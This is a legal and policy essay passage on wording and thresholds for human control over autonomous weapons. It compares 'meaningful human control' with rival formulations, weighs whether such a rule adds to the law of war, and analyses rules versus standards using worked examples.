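In early 2026 similar wording caused trouble in a commercial agreement. Anthropic prohibits the use of its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The Pentagon pressed the company to allow "any lawful use" instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. When the company held to its terms, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". A few hours later OpenAI announced that it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

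"Oversight" is a vague word, and people could disagree about whether a supervisor with an off switch provides it. But the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could impose any limit beyond what the law required, and apparently not about what the word meant.

OpenAI's clause, as Varella quotes it, bars the department from using the company's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". The clause sets no standard of its own and applies only where another rule requires human control. But American officials hold that the law of war does not require control for its own sake, and they deliberately wrote "judgment" into Pentagon policy instead, so the clause, read strictly, may forbid nothing.

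OpenAI could reply, as Roff argues, that requiring human judgement amounts to requiring human control. It could add that the United States has endorsed the expert group's statement that control is needed to comply with humanitarian law. On that reading, the clause adopts the directive, including its tests and its lack of a threshold. Unless the contract ties the clause to Pentagon policy as it stood at signing, the department could also change what the clause forbids by rewriting its own directive. Anthropic's term was no more exact, but the department could not redefine it.

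The phrases that Roff regards as equivalent may therefore have different effects in a binding text, where lawyers have to ask why the drafters chose one word over another. Enforcement is also a problem. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling AI that the military uses. A company that thought the Pentagon had broken such a clause therefore could not simply switch its system off.

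### Is every adjective equally vague?

Moyes answered critics of the word "meaningful" in a 2016 paper that listed "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" as possible substitutes. He argued that each would be just as vague until states defined the form of control they required. He suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because states had not invented it.

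The proposals are easier to judge side by side. The table takes each phrase together with its proposers' explanation of it.

| Wording | How much? | By whom? | Over what? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | More than nominal | Planners and operators | Each attack | Before each attack, and during a long one |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (Department of Defense) | Whatever suits the context | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Mainly before launch |
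| Good faith human judgement and care (United States) | Honesty and some care | Whoever relies on the weapon | Reliance on its functions | When deciding to rely on it |
| Mindful human control (Holland Michel) | Full attention | The user | Each decision to use force | While deciding |
| Meaningful human command (Hepworth and colleagues) | Not specified | The commander | The mission | Before and during the mission |

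Moyes is right about the amount of control, since none of the five wordings specifies how much information a commander should gather or how long a weapon may search. But his reply only partly defends "meaningful", because showing that the alternatives are just as vague does not make it any clearer.

He overstated the case if he meant that the choice of word makes no difference. In the same paper he preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it expresses a principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" depend on an outcome. The difference from "appropriate" matters in practice because, of the two, only "meaningful" implies a minimum that holds in every context. The nouns differ more than the adjectives. "Judgement" can end at launch, "command" can cover a whole campaign, and "control" at least suggests some influence over what the weapon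 does.

But the directive guides weapons designers mostly through its rules on testing, time, area and interfaces. If the Pentagon replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "meaningful human control" and changed nothing else, engineers would run much the same tests on the loitering munition, and the officials reviewing it would still have to decide for themselves whether two hours is too long.

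## Whether a human control rule adds anything to the laws of war

Whatever wording a government adopts for human control, people who use autonomous weapons must already obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Many critics infer that a separate rule on human control is either unnecessary or harmful. Their argument is a dilemma:

1. Distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind everyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever the weapon.
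2. A rule on human control demands either no more than these duties or something extra.
3. If it demands no more, it is redundant.
4. If it demands something extra, it is a new duty. Its supporters must then justify it separately, and it may conflict with the old duties.

Anderson and Waxman object to human control "insofar as its requirements are not already part of the others". Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguishes a "minimalist" view, in which human control is a guide to designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law, from a "maximalist" view, in which it is a separate principle alongside the existing ones. Hua prefers the minimalist view because states may be reluctant to accept new binding rules.

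The dilemma would apply even to a perfectly precise rule, but a vague phrase makes it harder to resolve. A supporter can say the rule only restates existing law when critics complain that it creates new law, and say it goes beyond existing law when they complain that it adds nothing.

### The case that existing law is enough

In its 2018 working paper, the United States accepted that commanders must make the legal judgements that distinction and proportionality require, whatever weapon they use, and that the weapon does not have to make them. The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals that civilian objects generally do not emit, and the people who fire it decide whether anything emitting such a signal in that area is a lawful target. The paper also describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a lawful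 target, so sending the weapon there is like shelling it. If the law already leaves these decisions to a person, a control rule would only repeat the law.

The rules on weapons themselves mostly concern what they do, not how people operate them. According to Anderson and Waxman, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering, or has harmful effects that nobody can control, as with a released virus. They argue that selecting its own targets does not by itself put a weapon in any of these categories. Whether an army may use such a weapon depends on the place, so one that is lawful in air combat over the open ocean could be unlawful in a city. States must also review new weapons, and very few weapons have their own treaties. Anderson and Waxman therefore ask what has gone wrong with the existing system that would justify adding to it.

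In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020), a law professor at Brigham Young University, makes the bolder claim that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precaution, prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. On his reading, a machine that could do the analysis equally well would satisfy the law. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible", not the "best application humanly possible".

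The wording of Article 57 partly supports him. Paragraph 2(a) assigns its duties, such as verifying the target, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the article doesn't specify who must take constant care to spare civilians, cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, or choose the least dangerous of several equivalent targets. The drafters may have seen no need in 1977 to specify that a person would do these things.

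Jensen's argument undermines the American one, so a government can't rely on both to show that a rule requiring human judgement is redundant. The rule would largely restate the law if the United States is right that commanders must make the legal judgements, but it would be new if Jensen is right that a machine may make them.

Jensen also relies on human duties when he answers the objection that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable. He reads "those who plan or decide" as covering every level of command, including whoever orders the weapon into battle. The drafting history supports a broad reading, and Swiss delegates complained that the words might burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibilities. But it is odd to hold commanders responsible for an analysis that none of them has to make. Jensen could reply that a commander may rely on a machine as she relies on her intelligence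 staff. The dispute would then be about how much reliance is reasonable, a question that supporters of a control rule want states to settle.

Existing law applies to every autonomous weapon but may not tell a commander how much control to keep. Hua looked for a minimum level of control in the duty of constant care and found that the treaty leaves "constant care" undefined. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion.

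Anti-personnel mines raised a similar problem. According to Crootof, campaigners argued that the general ban on indiscriminate weapons already outlawed the mines, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. Both sides accepted the general ban but disagreed about what it prohibited.

Redundancy is not always a fault. The Protocol states the rule of proportionality twice, in Article 51 as a ban on certain attacks and in Article 57 as an instruction to the people who plan them. According to a Red Cross guide that Crootof quotes, even the duty to review new weapons follows logically from the ban on using illegal ones. But a rule that tells a particular official to check a weapon before the army buys it is still useful. The redundancy objection is therefore strongest against a control rule so general that it gives nobody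 a definite task.

### What a stricter rule might cost

Crootof wants human control to supplement existing law, because an operator with more control is more likely to be able to take precautions. But she proposes treating distinction, proportionality and precautions as an "interpretive floor", so that nobody could interpret human control in a way that weakened them.

Her example is a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The pilot can look at the target on arrival and turn back, so a rule that required full awareness and a way to abort would favour the bomber. But the munition keeps the crew out of danger, and its accuracy lets the commander use less force, which makes civilian harm less likely. A strict control rule could therefore lead to more deaths on both sides.

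The example works well against the robot arms control committee's definition, which Crootof was criticising, but not against most other definitions, which would allow such a munition because a person has chosen its target.

A weapon that selects targets better than people do would be a harder case. Suppose tests showed that an autonomous munition struck the wrong vehicle once in a hundred attacks, while crews choosing targets by video did so once in twenty. Article 57 requires a commander to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons, which supports choosing the munition, but a control rule might forbid it. Anderson and Waxman think this would be a mistake. They argue that the core principles of the law of war all concern effects, whereas a control rule requires a particular way of fighting. They want the law to favour whichever does less harm, whether person or machine.

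The law of war forbids some weapons even where they would do less harm than the lawful alternative. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, soldiers may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, even to avoid shelling a building and killing everyone inside. One reason for such a ban is that people may misuse a weapon that is harmless in the case its defenders describe. In May 2025 Human Rights Watch reminded the Geneva expert group's chair that supporters of cluster munitions used to say it would be safe to fire them at tanks in a desert. States that had acquired them then used them repeatedly in towns.

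Anderson and Waxman's objection also describes a drawback of the rule, not a legal contradiction. A commander who doesn't use a forbidden weapon, such as tear gas, is not neglecting a feasible precaution. Whether the drawback is real depends on how well the machines perform, and Anderson and Waxman claim only that a machine might someday do better in some circumstances.

Hua gives a more specific reason to expect this. A weapon that learns from experience might process intelligence much faster than a person and update its plans as the battle changes. Requiring approval before each attack would slow it down, and an operator with less information than the machine could hardly check its work. This is a good argument against token approval but a much weaker one against limits that people set before launch. Hua also concedes that learning systems are hard to predict and understand, which are reasons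 to set such limits.

### One attack or forty

The organisation Article 36 argues that a control rule would protect existing legal duties from the broadening of the term "attack" that Moyes feared, without repeating those duties or competing with them. Much depends on the size of the attack.

Suppose an enemy brigade is retreating with forty armoured vehicles across 300 square kilometres of farmland and villages. A commander releases forty munitions, and over the next 24 hours each will look for one vehicle that matches a profile and strike it. Her staff expect thirty of the vehicles to be in open country, where the strikes would harm no civilians, and the other ten to be in villages, where each strike would kill about three civilians.

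If the mission counts as one attack, the commander weighs thirty civilian deaths against the destruction of a brigade's armour, and she might well decide that the harm is not excessive. If it counts as forty attacks, thirty of them raise no difficulty, but in each of the other ten she must weigh three deaths against one vehicle. She might accept three deaths to destroy a vehicle that is still fighting, but not to destroy one that has broken down. The mission could therefore be lawful as a whole although some of its strikes would be unlawful if judged separately.

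The size of the attack also affects the other duties in the Protocol:

| Provision of Additional Protocol I | Mission as one attack | Mission as forty attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(4)(a): direct the attack at a specific military objective | The objective is the brigade's armour | The objective is a particular vehicle |
| Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii): no excessive civilian harm | Thirty deaths against forty vehicles | In ten cases, three deaths against one vehicle |
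| Article 52(2): the target must offer a definite military advantage at the time | The commander decides once, at launch | Someone decides for each vehicle, near the time of the strike |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i): do everything feasible to verify the target | Staff check what the profile will match in the area | Someone checks each vehicle |
| Article 57(2)(b): cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Someone stops the whole mission | Someone calls off a single strike |

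Article 36 reads these provisions as requiring a new human judgement about each objective. It argues that programming that judgement into a machine beforehand would abandon the case-by-case approach the rules depend on. Twenty hours into the mission, a crew may have abandoned its vehicle, or a family may be sheltering beside it. Human Rights Watch also holds that whoever uses the weapon has to assess proportionality at the time of each attack.

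The United States recognises the same danger in its working paper. It gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after an attack is authorised but before the strike, and classes the strike as an "unintended engagement" even if the target was an authorised one. It relies on weapons design and military policy to prevent this, whereas Article 36 wants an international rule. Even Jensen holds that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when new evidence arrives, whether from outside or from its own sensors, though he would let the machine make that decision.

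The Protocol does limit how far a commander can merge targets. Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town or village as one. But this rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, and forty guided munitions that each strike one vehicle arguably do not treat a village as a single target. It is therefore weak support for a critic who argues that the law already prevents the stretching of attacks. Britain favoured the larger unit when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, declaring that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not only of isolated parts. The declaration leaves open how large an attack may be.

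A critic could also say that generals have always ordered large operations. But in an ordinary offensive, pilots, gun crews and junior officers make further decisions after the general gives the order, and the duties in Article 57 can bind them too. If the commander in the example releases the munitions and nobody intervenes, no one makes any further decisions after hers.

The argument that the word "attack" can be stretched is the best reply to the charge that a human control rule is redundant, because it identifies a gap in the law that would remain however accurate machines became. But requiring "meaningful human control over individual attacks" would not close that gap by itself, since the phrase also depends on the undefined word "attack". States would have to limit the area, duration or number of targets of each attack.

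In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's school for military lawyers, Cook calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful" without refinement, but recommends adding it to existing law with a test of time, geography and discernment. Limits on time and geography would make it much harder to treat a commander's mission as one attack.

### Police and border guards

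Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. If police used an autonomous weapon against rioters in peacetime, the Protocol's duties would not apply, so the dilemma's redundancy objection fails for a control rule that covers policing. Human Rights Watch expects governments to use these weapons in law enforcement and wants a treaty that covers all circumstances. In May 2025 it complained that the expert group's draft covered only armed conflict and humanitarian law.

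Critics could restate the dilemma using human rights law, which already limits the force that police may use, but that law is unsettled on autonomous weapons. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee said that weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise "difficult legal and ethical questions" and that states should not put them into operation unless they have established that their use conforms with the right. The committee did not decide whether it could.

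A rule for policing would also need different wording. "Individual attacks" is a term from the law of war, and a police officer who shoots a suspect does not carry out an attack in that sense. This may be a reason to prefer "control over the use of force", the wording Human Rights Watch uses.

### The freedom not to fire

Some supporters of a control rule accept that it would be new and try to justify it on other grounds. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, and still object to them.

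Their argument starts from the fact that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to. They recall George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, though he could lawfully have done so. They argue that the possibility of such a choice, whether from pity or whim, helps preserve human dignity in war. An autonomous weapon would remove that choice because it would strike whatever matched its instructions. It could also lead armies to routinely use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

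Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges arguments that rest on human qualities. He argues that anyone who counts the times soldiers show compassion must also count the times they fail to show it and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they are defending choice, not kindness. But soldiers use that choice for revenge as well as mercy, which makes it harder to value when it leads to more deaths.

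Artillery is also a difficulty for the dignity objection. A gunner who fires at map coordinates twenty kilometres away never sees the enemy, yet few people think that howitzers violate human dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the gunner at least chooses to fire at a particular place and moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike or when. But then the objection depends on how long and how widely the weapon searches, and it would hardly apply to a sensor-fused shell.

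They accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker if engineers built weapons that were more restrained than the law requires. Anderson and Waxman would agree that a large enough reduction in deaths would outweigh dignity, so the dispute is partly about how large the reduction has to be.

The lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit control rule in humanitarian law and look for one in the Martens clause, which appeals to "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where treaties are silent. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, uses the same clause to reach the opposite conclusion. He thinks the clause is meant to protect civilians and fighters, so it would favour a machine that harmed fewer of them.

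The Red Cross tried a similar method in its 2009 guidance, which used general principles to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against lawful targets. Key states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky add that governments could use the same method to expand what military necessity allows. They think human rights law offers a firmer basis, although states may not accept that either, and they would prefer that states write new rules. So even Shany and Shereshevsky, who recently defended human control, largely concede that a clear rule would be new law.

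### Who answers for a mistake

In 2016 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued that a control rule would let courts assign legal liability and so avoid an "accountability gap". The United States denies the gap exists, arguing that people are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose, and that machines are not "intervening moral agents" who could take the blame instead.

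Crootof believes that the accountability gap exists but doubts that human control can close it. She imagines a trained, well-informed operator who launches a thoroughly tested, largely predictable weapon. The weapon unexpectedly kills civilians on a scale that would amount to a serious violation of the law. Everyone knows who was in control, but no court can convict anyone because international criminal law requires wilful action and nobody acted wilfully. She proposes a system of "war torts" that would hold states liable and compensate victims.

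Her example shows the limits of a control rule, because the operator would have complied with it. The rule could still help with careless users. If a commander launched a weapon without finding out what its profile would match, she would break the rule at that moment, whether or not anyone died. Prosecutors might be unable to charge her with a war crime, but her army could discipline her and other states could hold her state responsible. Jensen, like Anderson and Waxman, thinks such measures matter as much as trials, so on this point a control rule would fit the critics' own view of accountability.

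### What the rule would add

The answer to the dilemma depends on which requirement states adopt:

- **Compliance with existing duties.** A rule that requires whatever control distinction, proportionality and precautions already demand would add no new duty. It could still be useful if it gave designers and commanders definite tasks.
- **A human judgement on each attack.** This would add little if the United States describes existing law correctly, and a new duty if Jensen does. Either way, a commander could still treat forty strikes as one attack.
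- **A human judgement on each attack, with limits on its area, duration and targets.** This would close the gap that Article 36 identified. It would forbid some uses of accurate weapons but would leave short, narrow searches lawful.
- **A person able to hold back each strike.** This would protect soldiers whom the law allows an enemy to kill. It would also exclude weapons that might harm fewer people overall, so it depends most heavily on the argument from dignity.
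- **Full awareness of the target area and a way to abort.** This would outlaw many weapons now in lawful use and would fall foul of Crootof's floor.
- **Control over all uses of force.** This would extend any of the other requirements to policing, where the law of war imposes no duties for it to repeat.

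## Rules and standards: where a threshold could be set

States can limit how widely a weapon may search with what lawyers call a rule, such as a ban on searches of more than five square kilometres, or with a standard, such as a ban on searches of an area too wide for the commander to know what is in it. A rule settles in advance what people may not do, so whoever applies it only has to establish the facts, while a standard leaves much of that question to be decided case by case. "Meaningful human control" is a standard, and so are proportionality and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

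In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) compares two sets of orders for a police officer. Under the first, she may cite anyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour and nobody else, so she only needs to measure speed. Under the second, she must "ensure safe driving", so she also has to decide what is safe. Schauer treats these as points on a continuum, and most laws lie between them.

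### What each form costs

A rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right number before anyone uses it. It takes less effort to apply, because under a standard each person who acts, and each judge who reviews the act, has to work out what the standard requires. In an economic analysis of this difference, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that the choice between them depends mainly on how often the law will be applied.

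Suppose that agreeing on a maximum search area for one type of munition would take 3,000 more days of trials and negotiation than agreeing on a general phrase, and that a legal adviser would need half a day longer per launch to apply the phrase than the number. The number would then save time overall after 3,000 ÷ 0.5 = 6,000 launches. An army that fires thousands of these munitions a month would soon reach that total, while a navy that fires a dozen missiles in a decade never would. The launches must be similar enough for one number to suit them all. The calculation also assumes that a legislator who puts in the time can write the rule, but in Geneva any party can refuse to agree, whatever the others offer.

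Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A commander can look up a numerical threshold, but can only guess how a judge would later apply a standard.

He also treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can be a long table of permitted areas for each sensor, terrain and hour of the day, and a standard can be a single word. A detailed rule could therefore meet the American objection that no single level of control suits every weapon, but it would be harder to write and learn.

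Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. As DeCew notes in a review of his book on the subject, Schauer does not regard such rules as defective, because people who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes. He asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. Some of the six may look absurd, and a sensible person would have avoided them, but that person's mistakes in the other cases also count.

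Schauer argues that rules also allocate power. Most people would not want a police officer to place an unauthorised wiretap, even if she were certain it would do only good, because making exceptions is someone else's job. If a treaty set a numerical limit, the negotiating states would decide how wide a search may be, whereas a standard would leave that decision to each army and its commanders. Russia claims that power when it insists that each state choose its own "forms and methods" of control.

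### Exact numbers in the law of war

Humanitarian law has plenty of precise figures. In *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, Cohen (2008) cites the Third Geneva Convention, which sets monthly advances of pay for prisoners of war, from eight Swiss francs for a private to 75 for a general. But Cohen's main claim is that this body of law has been moving from rules towards standards.

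Weapons treaties contain figures of their own. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans munitions that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
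- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, so that it goes dead when, for example, its battery runs out.

A reviewer can check most of these conditions by reading a parts list and weighing the submunitions. The SMArt 155 and BONUS shells each carry two submunitions heavy enough to qualify, so states that joined the Convention could keep them. The third condition, that each submunition find and engage a single target, is awkward for campaigners who also want human control, because it exempts a shell partly for finding its own target. The drafters wanted to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions, and a submunition that seeks out one vehicle is an improvement for those purposes. The threshold is exact, but it does not regulate who chooses the vehicle.

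The other example comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the talks on autonomous weapons. Its *Amended Protocol II*, adopted in 1996, requires mines to "strictly comply" with a technical annex. Mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation, as UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* explains. For anti-personnel mines of this kind, the annex allows no more than 10 per cent to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still work as mines after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation may fail in only one in a hundred of those.

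A parts list is not enough to check these figures. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one mine in a thousand stays live, testers would have to check about 3,000 mines and find none still live. But they can do this on a test range before any war.

The mine rules also show that numbers can make a standard more precise. The general ban on indiscriminate weapons could not settle the dispute over "smart" mines, but the protocol sets numerical reliability requirements for them. The 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, smart or not, so its parties no longer need those figures.

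The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can therefore agree on exact limits by consensus, although they often fail to. During their 2006 talks on anti-vehicle mines, a United Nations paper listed "detectability" and "active life" as the most controversial issues. Both called for figures. The talks produced no protocol. In 2008 the parties spent nearly seven weeks on cluster munitions without agreeing on a text. The five conditions above come from a separate conference in Dublin, which several major military powers did not attend.

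Control is also harder to measure than a munition because it depends on a person, a weapon and a place together, while a submunition weighs the same whoever fires it and wherever it lands. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) gives two reasons why a binding duty of human control is so difficult to write, which are the need for new diplomatic language and the military value of autonomy.

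### Five candidate thresholds

A rule can be judged over- or under-inclusive only against its purpose. Nearly all the rival definitions of meaningful human control share the purpose of ensuring that a person understands what an attack will hit well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. The table shows how well five possible rules serve that purpose. The figures in the second and third rules are invented because states have not agreed on any.

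| Rule | A case it wrongly forbids | A case it wrongly allows | Evasion and ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | A ship's gun that must fire before the crew has noticed the incoming missile | An operator who approves every proposal unread | Easy to evade, if one approval can cover a long list |
| At least 60 seconds to review each target | A ten-second reply to a tank that is shelling the crew's own side | A full minute spent on an out-of-date picture | Easy to evade, by reviewing many targets at once |
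| A search of at most 5 square kilometres and 30 minutes | A six-hour search of 400 square kilometres of closed sea for a warship | A 15-minute search over a market town | Harder to evade, but ages as sensors improve |
| No weapon that selects people as targets | A gun that defends a remote post against soldiers storming it at night | A munition that strikes a bus for its warm engine | Fairly hard to evade, and ages slowly |
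| A working abort function | A missile that takes two minutes to reach a radar its crew has checked | A munition with an off switch that nobody is watching | Easy to meet on paper, and an enemy can jam it |

Requiring a person to approve each target has the most support among campaigners, but it would prohibit some useful defences and allow approvals given without review. Crootof points out that automatic defences work so well because they can identify and strike a threat, possibly before anyone knows it exists. States could exempt defence against incoming munitions, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, which would allow the ship's gun but would not stop operators from approving targets without reading the information. Crootof calls a weapon "effectively autonomous" when its operator lacks sufficient time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. This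 describes the problem well, but "sufficient" is still a standard rather than a rule.

A minimum review time replaces "sufficient" with a number. Under a 60-second rule, an operator who reviews targets one at a time can approve at most 60 an hour. If the screen shows ten at once, the same operator can approve 600, each displayed for a full minute. Drafters could respond by capping each operator at 20 approvals an hour, which allows three minutes per target. An army that wanted faster approvals would then add operators, perhaps with less training, and the drafters would need a clause on training. Each added clause makes the rule more complex, and somebody must still check whether the operators read what was on the screen.

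The ban on selecting people is the most durable of the five. Reviewers can examine a target profile long before anyone uses the weapon, and human bodies do not change with technology. But designers could get round the ban with a profile that matches a rifle, a motorcycle or a mobile phone signal, and the weapon would kill whoever was holding it. The law on mines has a similar problem, because *Amended Protocol II* defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it. Austria declared in 1998 that an anti-handling device does not by itself bring an anti-vehicle mine under this definition, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Such a device can still kill a person who tries to lift the mine. People who think a machine should never select a human target will deny that the rule gets the remote post wrong, because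 they think control should also protect dignity and so judge the rule's mistakes differently.

A rule requiring an abort function looks the easiest to test. Engineers could require, for instance, that 99 of every 100 abort commands take effect within two seconds. A weapon that passes on a test range may still fail when an enemy jams the link, so drafters would also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it must abort, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, and states that expect heavy jamming would resist the rule. If it may continue, the rule is much less useful because the commander can't abort the attack while the link is jammed.

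### A limit on area and time, worked through

The limit on area and time produces mistakes because it leaves out how often civilian objects that match the target profile turn up. If that rate is *r* per square kilometre per hour, a weapon searching *A* square kilometres for *T* hours should meet about *r* × *A* × *T* such objects.

Suppose that in the closed sea a matching civilian ship appears once in every 240,000 square-kilometre-hours. The search covers 400 × 6 = 2,400 of these, so the expected number of wrong matches is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent. Over the market town, suppose that four matching vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour. If the search covers one square kilometre for a quarter of an hour, the expected number of wrong matches is 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1, and if the vehicles appear at random, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. The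 rule forbids the search at sea and allows the one over the town.

A natural way round the limit would be to split a large search into small ones. To cover the 300 square kilometres of the retreating brigade for 24 hours, a commander would need 60 zones of five square kilometres, with 48 successive launches in each, or 2,880 launches in total. If an officer has to make a fresh decision for each launch, the officer still exercises much of the human judgement that the limit was meant to secure. If one order can release them all, the limit achieves almost nothing. The limit would therefore have to apply to the combined total of all munitions released on a single order.

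It is harder to keep an area limit from going out of date. A new sensor that confuses a lorry with a missile launcher a tenth as often cuts *r* by nine-tenths and makes the search over the town much safer, but the permitted area stays the same. States could instead limit the risk, and forbid any search with more than a 5 per cent chance of meeting a wrong match. That limit would sort the two cases correctly, and it would still be a rule in Kaplow's sense, because states would have fixed its content in advance. But a commander could apply it only with an estimate of *r* for that place and hour, and nobody outside her army could check that estimate as they could check the size of an area.

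Schauer argues that a rule that fits badly may still do better than the alternative. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed launches, 900 are acceptable and 100 are not. A rule limiting area and time wrongly forbids 60 of the acceptable launches and wrongly allows 20 of the others. Commanders who apply "meaningful human control" under pressure, and who want to launch, wrongly forbid only 10 but wrongly allow 40. The standard produces fewer mistakes, 50 against 80. But the rule wrongly allows 20 fewer launches while wrongly forbidding 50 more, so it is the better choice if a wrongly allowed launch is more than two and a half times as bad as a wrongly forbidden one. Critics who worry about losing useful weapons and campaigners who worry about civilian deaths could accept these figures and still choose differently.

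### The case for leaving the threshold open

Crootof thinks that the vagueness of "meaningful human control" may be its strength. She argues that states often find it easier to accept a vague principle and work out its content afterwards, as they did when they declared that everyone has the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. She also argues that a flexible term can forbid the extreme cases now and adapt to weapons that nobody has yet designed, which she considers especially useful in law on new weapons. Schauer gives her some support, since he accepts that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly may fit badly in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined.

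She expects that if states added the principle to their legal reviews of new weapons, their decisions would gradually show what it means.

The difficulty with a standard is that somebody has to apply it. According to Cohen, people make decisions before the fact under a rule and after the fact under a standard. In domestic law, judges make many of these later decisions, and everyone else learns from their judgments what the standard requires. Attacks in war rarely reach a court, because no international court has automatic authority over them, the attacker usually holds the evidence, and the strike may have destroyed the rest.

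Courts occasionally apply a broad standard while fighting is still going on. In 2004 Israel's High Court ruled on the army's conduct during fighting in Gaza. It relied on Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which requires respect for civilians' persons, honour, family rights and religious practices, and held that the army must let relatives attend the funerals of civilians it had killed. The court had time to rule on funerals, but no court could rule in time to affect a missile two minutes from its target.

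Courts do not always make a standard stricter. Cohen notes that the Hague Regulations let an occupying army take property for its "needs", a term with a fairly specific meaning for soldiers. In two cases in the 1970s, the same Israeli court accepted that the army had taken private land for its needs, although Israeli settlements then used the land. Cohen suspects that some courts use broad standards to limit measures that a strict reading of the older rules would have banned.

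Without a court, the decision falls to whoever acts last. Schauer warns that if nobody treats rules as binding, ultimate authority ends up with "the last and most immediate decisionmaker", such as the police officer on the beat. In an attack this is the commander, who then judges her own conduct. Military lawyers and weapons reviewers can hold her to something stricter, but they work for one army, and much of what they decide stays secret. States can settle what a standard means through practice only if they can see each other's practice.

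Crootof's argument is therefore much stronger for weapons reviews than for launches. A reviewer has months, test results and the power to refuse approval, and each new type of weapon raises questions that no drafter could have listed in advance. A commander may face nearly the same decision hundreds of times in a campaign, with little time and a strong stake in the answer. Kaplow's frequency test therefore favours a standard for the reviewer and a rule for the commander.

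### Combining them

Existing law already mixes rules and standards, sometimes within one article. Article 3 of *Amended Protocol II* prohibits mines of a nature to cause superfluous injury, which is a standard. The next paragraph requires strict compliance with the figures in the technical annex. The one after that bans mines with a mechanism specifically designed to detonate when an ordinary mine detector passes over them, a rule that needs no figure.

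A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same pattern, and the proposal with the most support in Geneva also pairs prohibitions with general requirements. The bans would cover the few things states can describe exactly, such as weapons that select people. Each launch order would have a limit on area and time, and a general duty of meaningful human control would cover the rest.

Drafters would have to make clear that meeting the limit does not satisfy the duty. Otherwise a commander could defend the search over the market town by pointing out that it took only 15 minutes. In the example of 1,000 launches, suppose each launch must pass both the limit and the standard, and commanders' mistakes are unrelated to the limit's errors. Wrongly allowed launches fall to about 8, while wrongly forbidden ones rise to about 69. The combination beats the standard alone if a wrongly allowed launch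 is nearly twice as bad as a wrongly forbidden one. The gain would be smaller if commanders tended to misjudge the small, crowded places that the limit allows.

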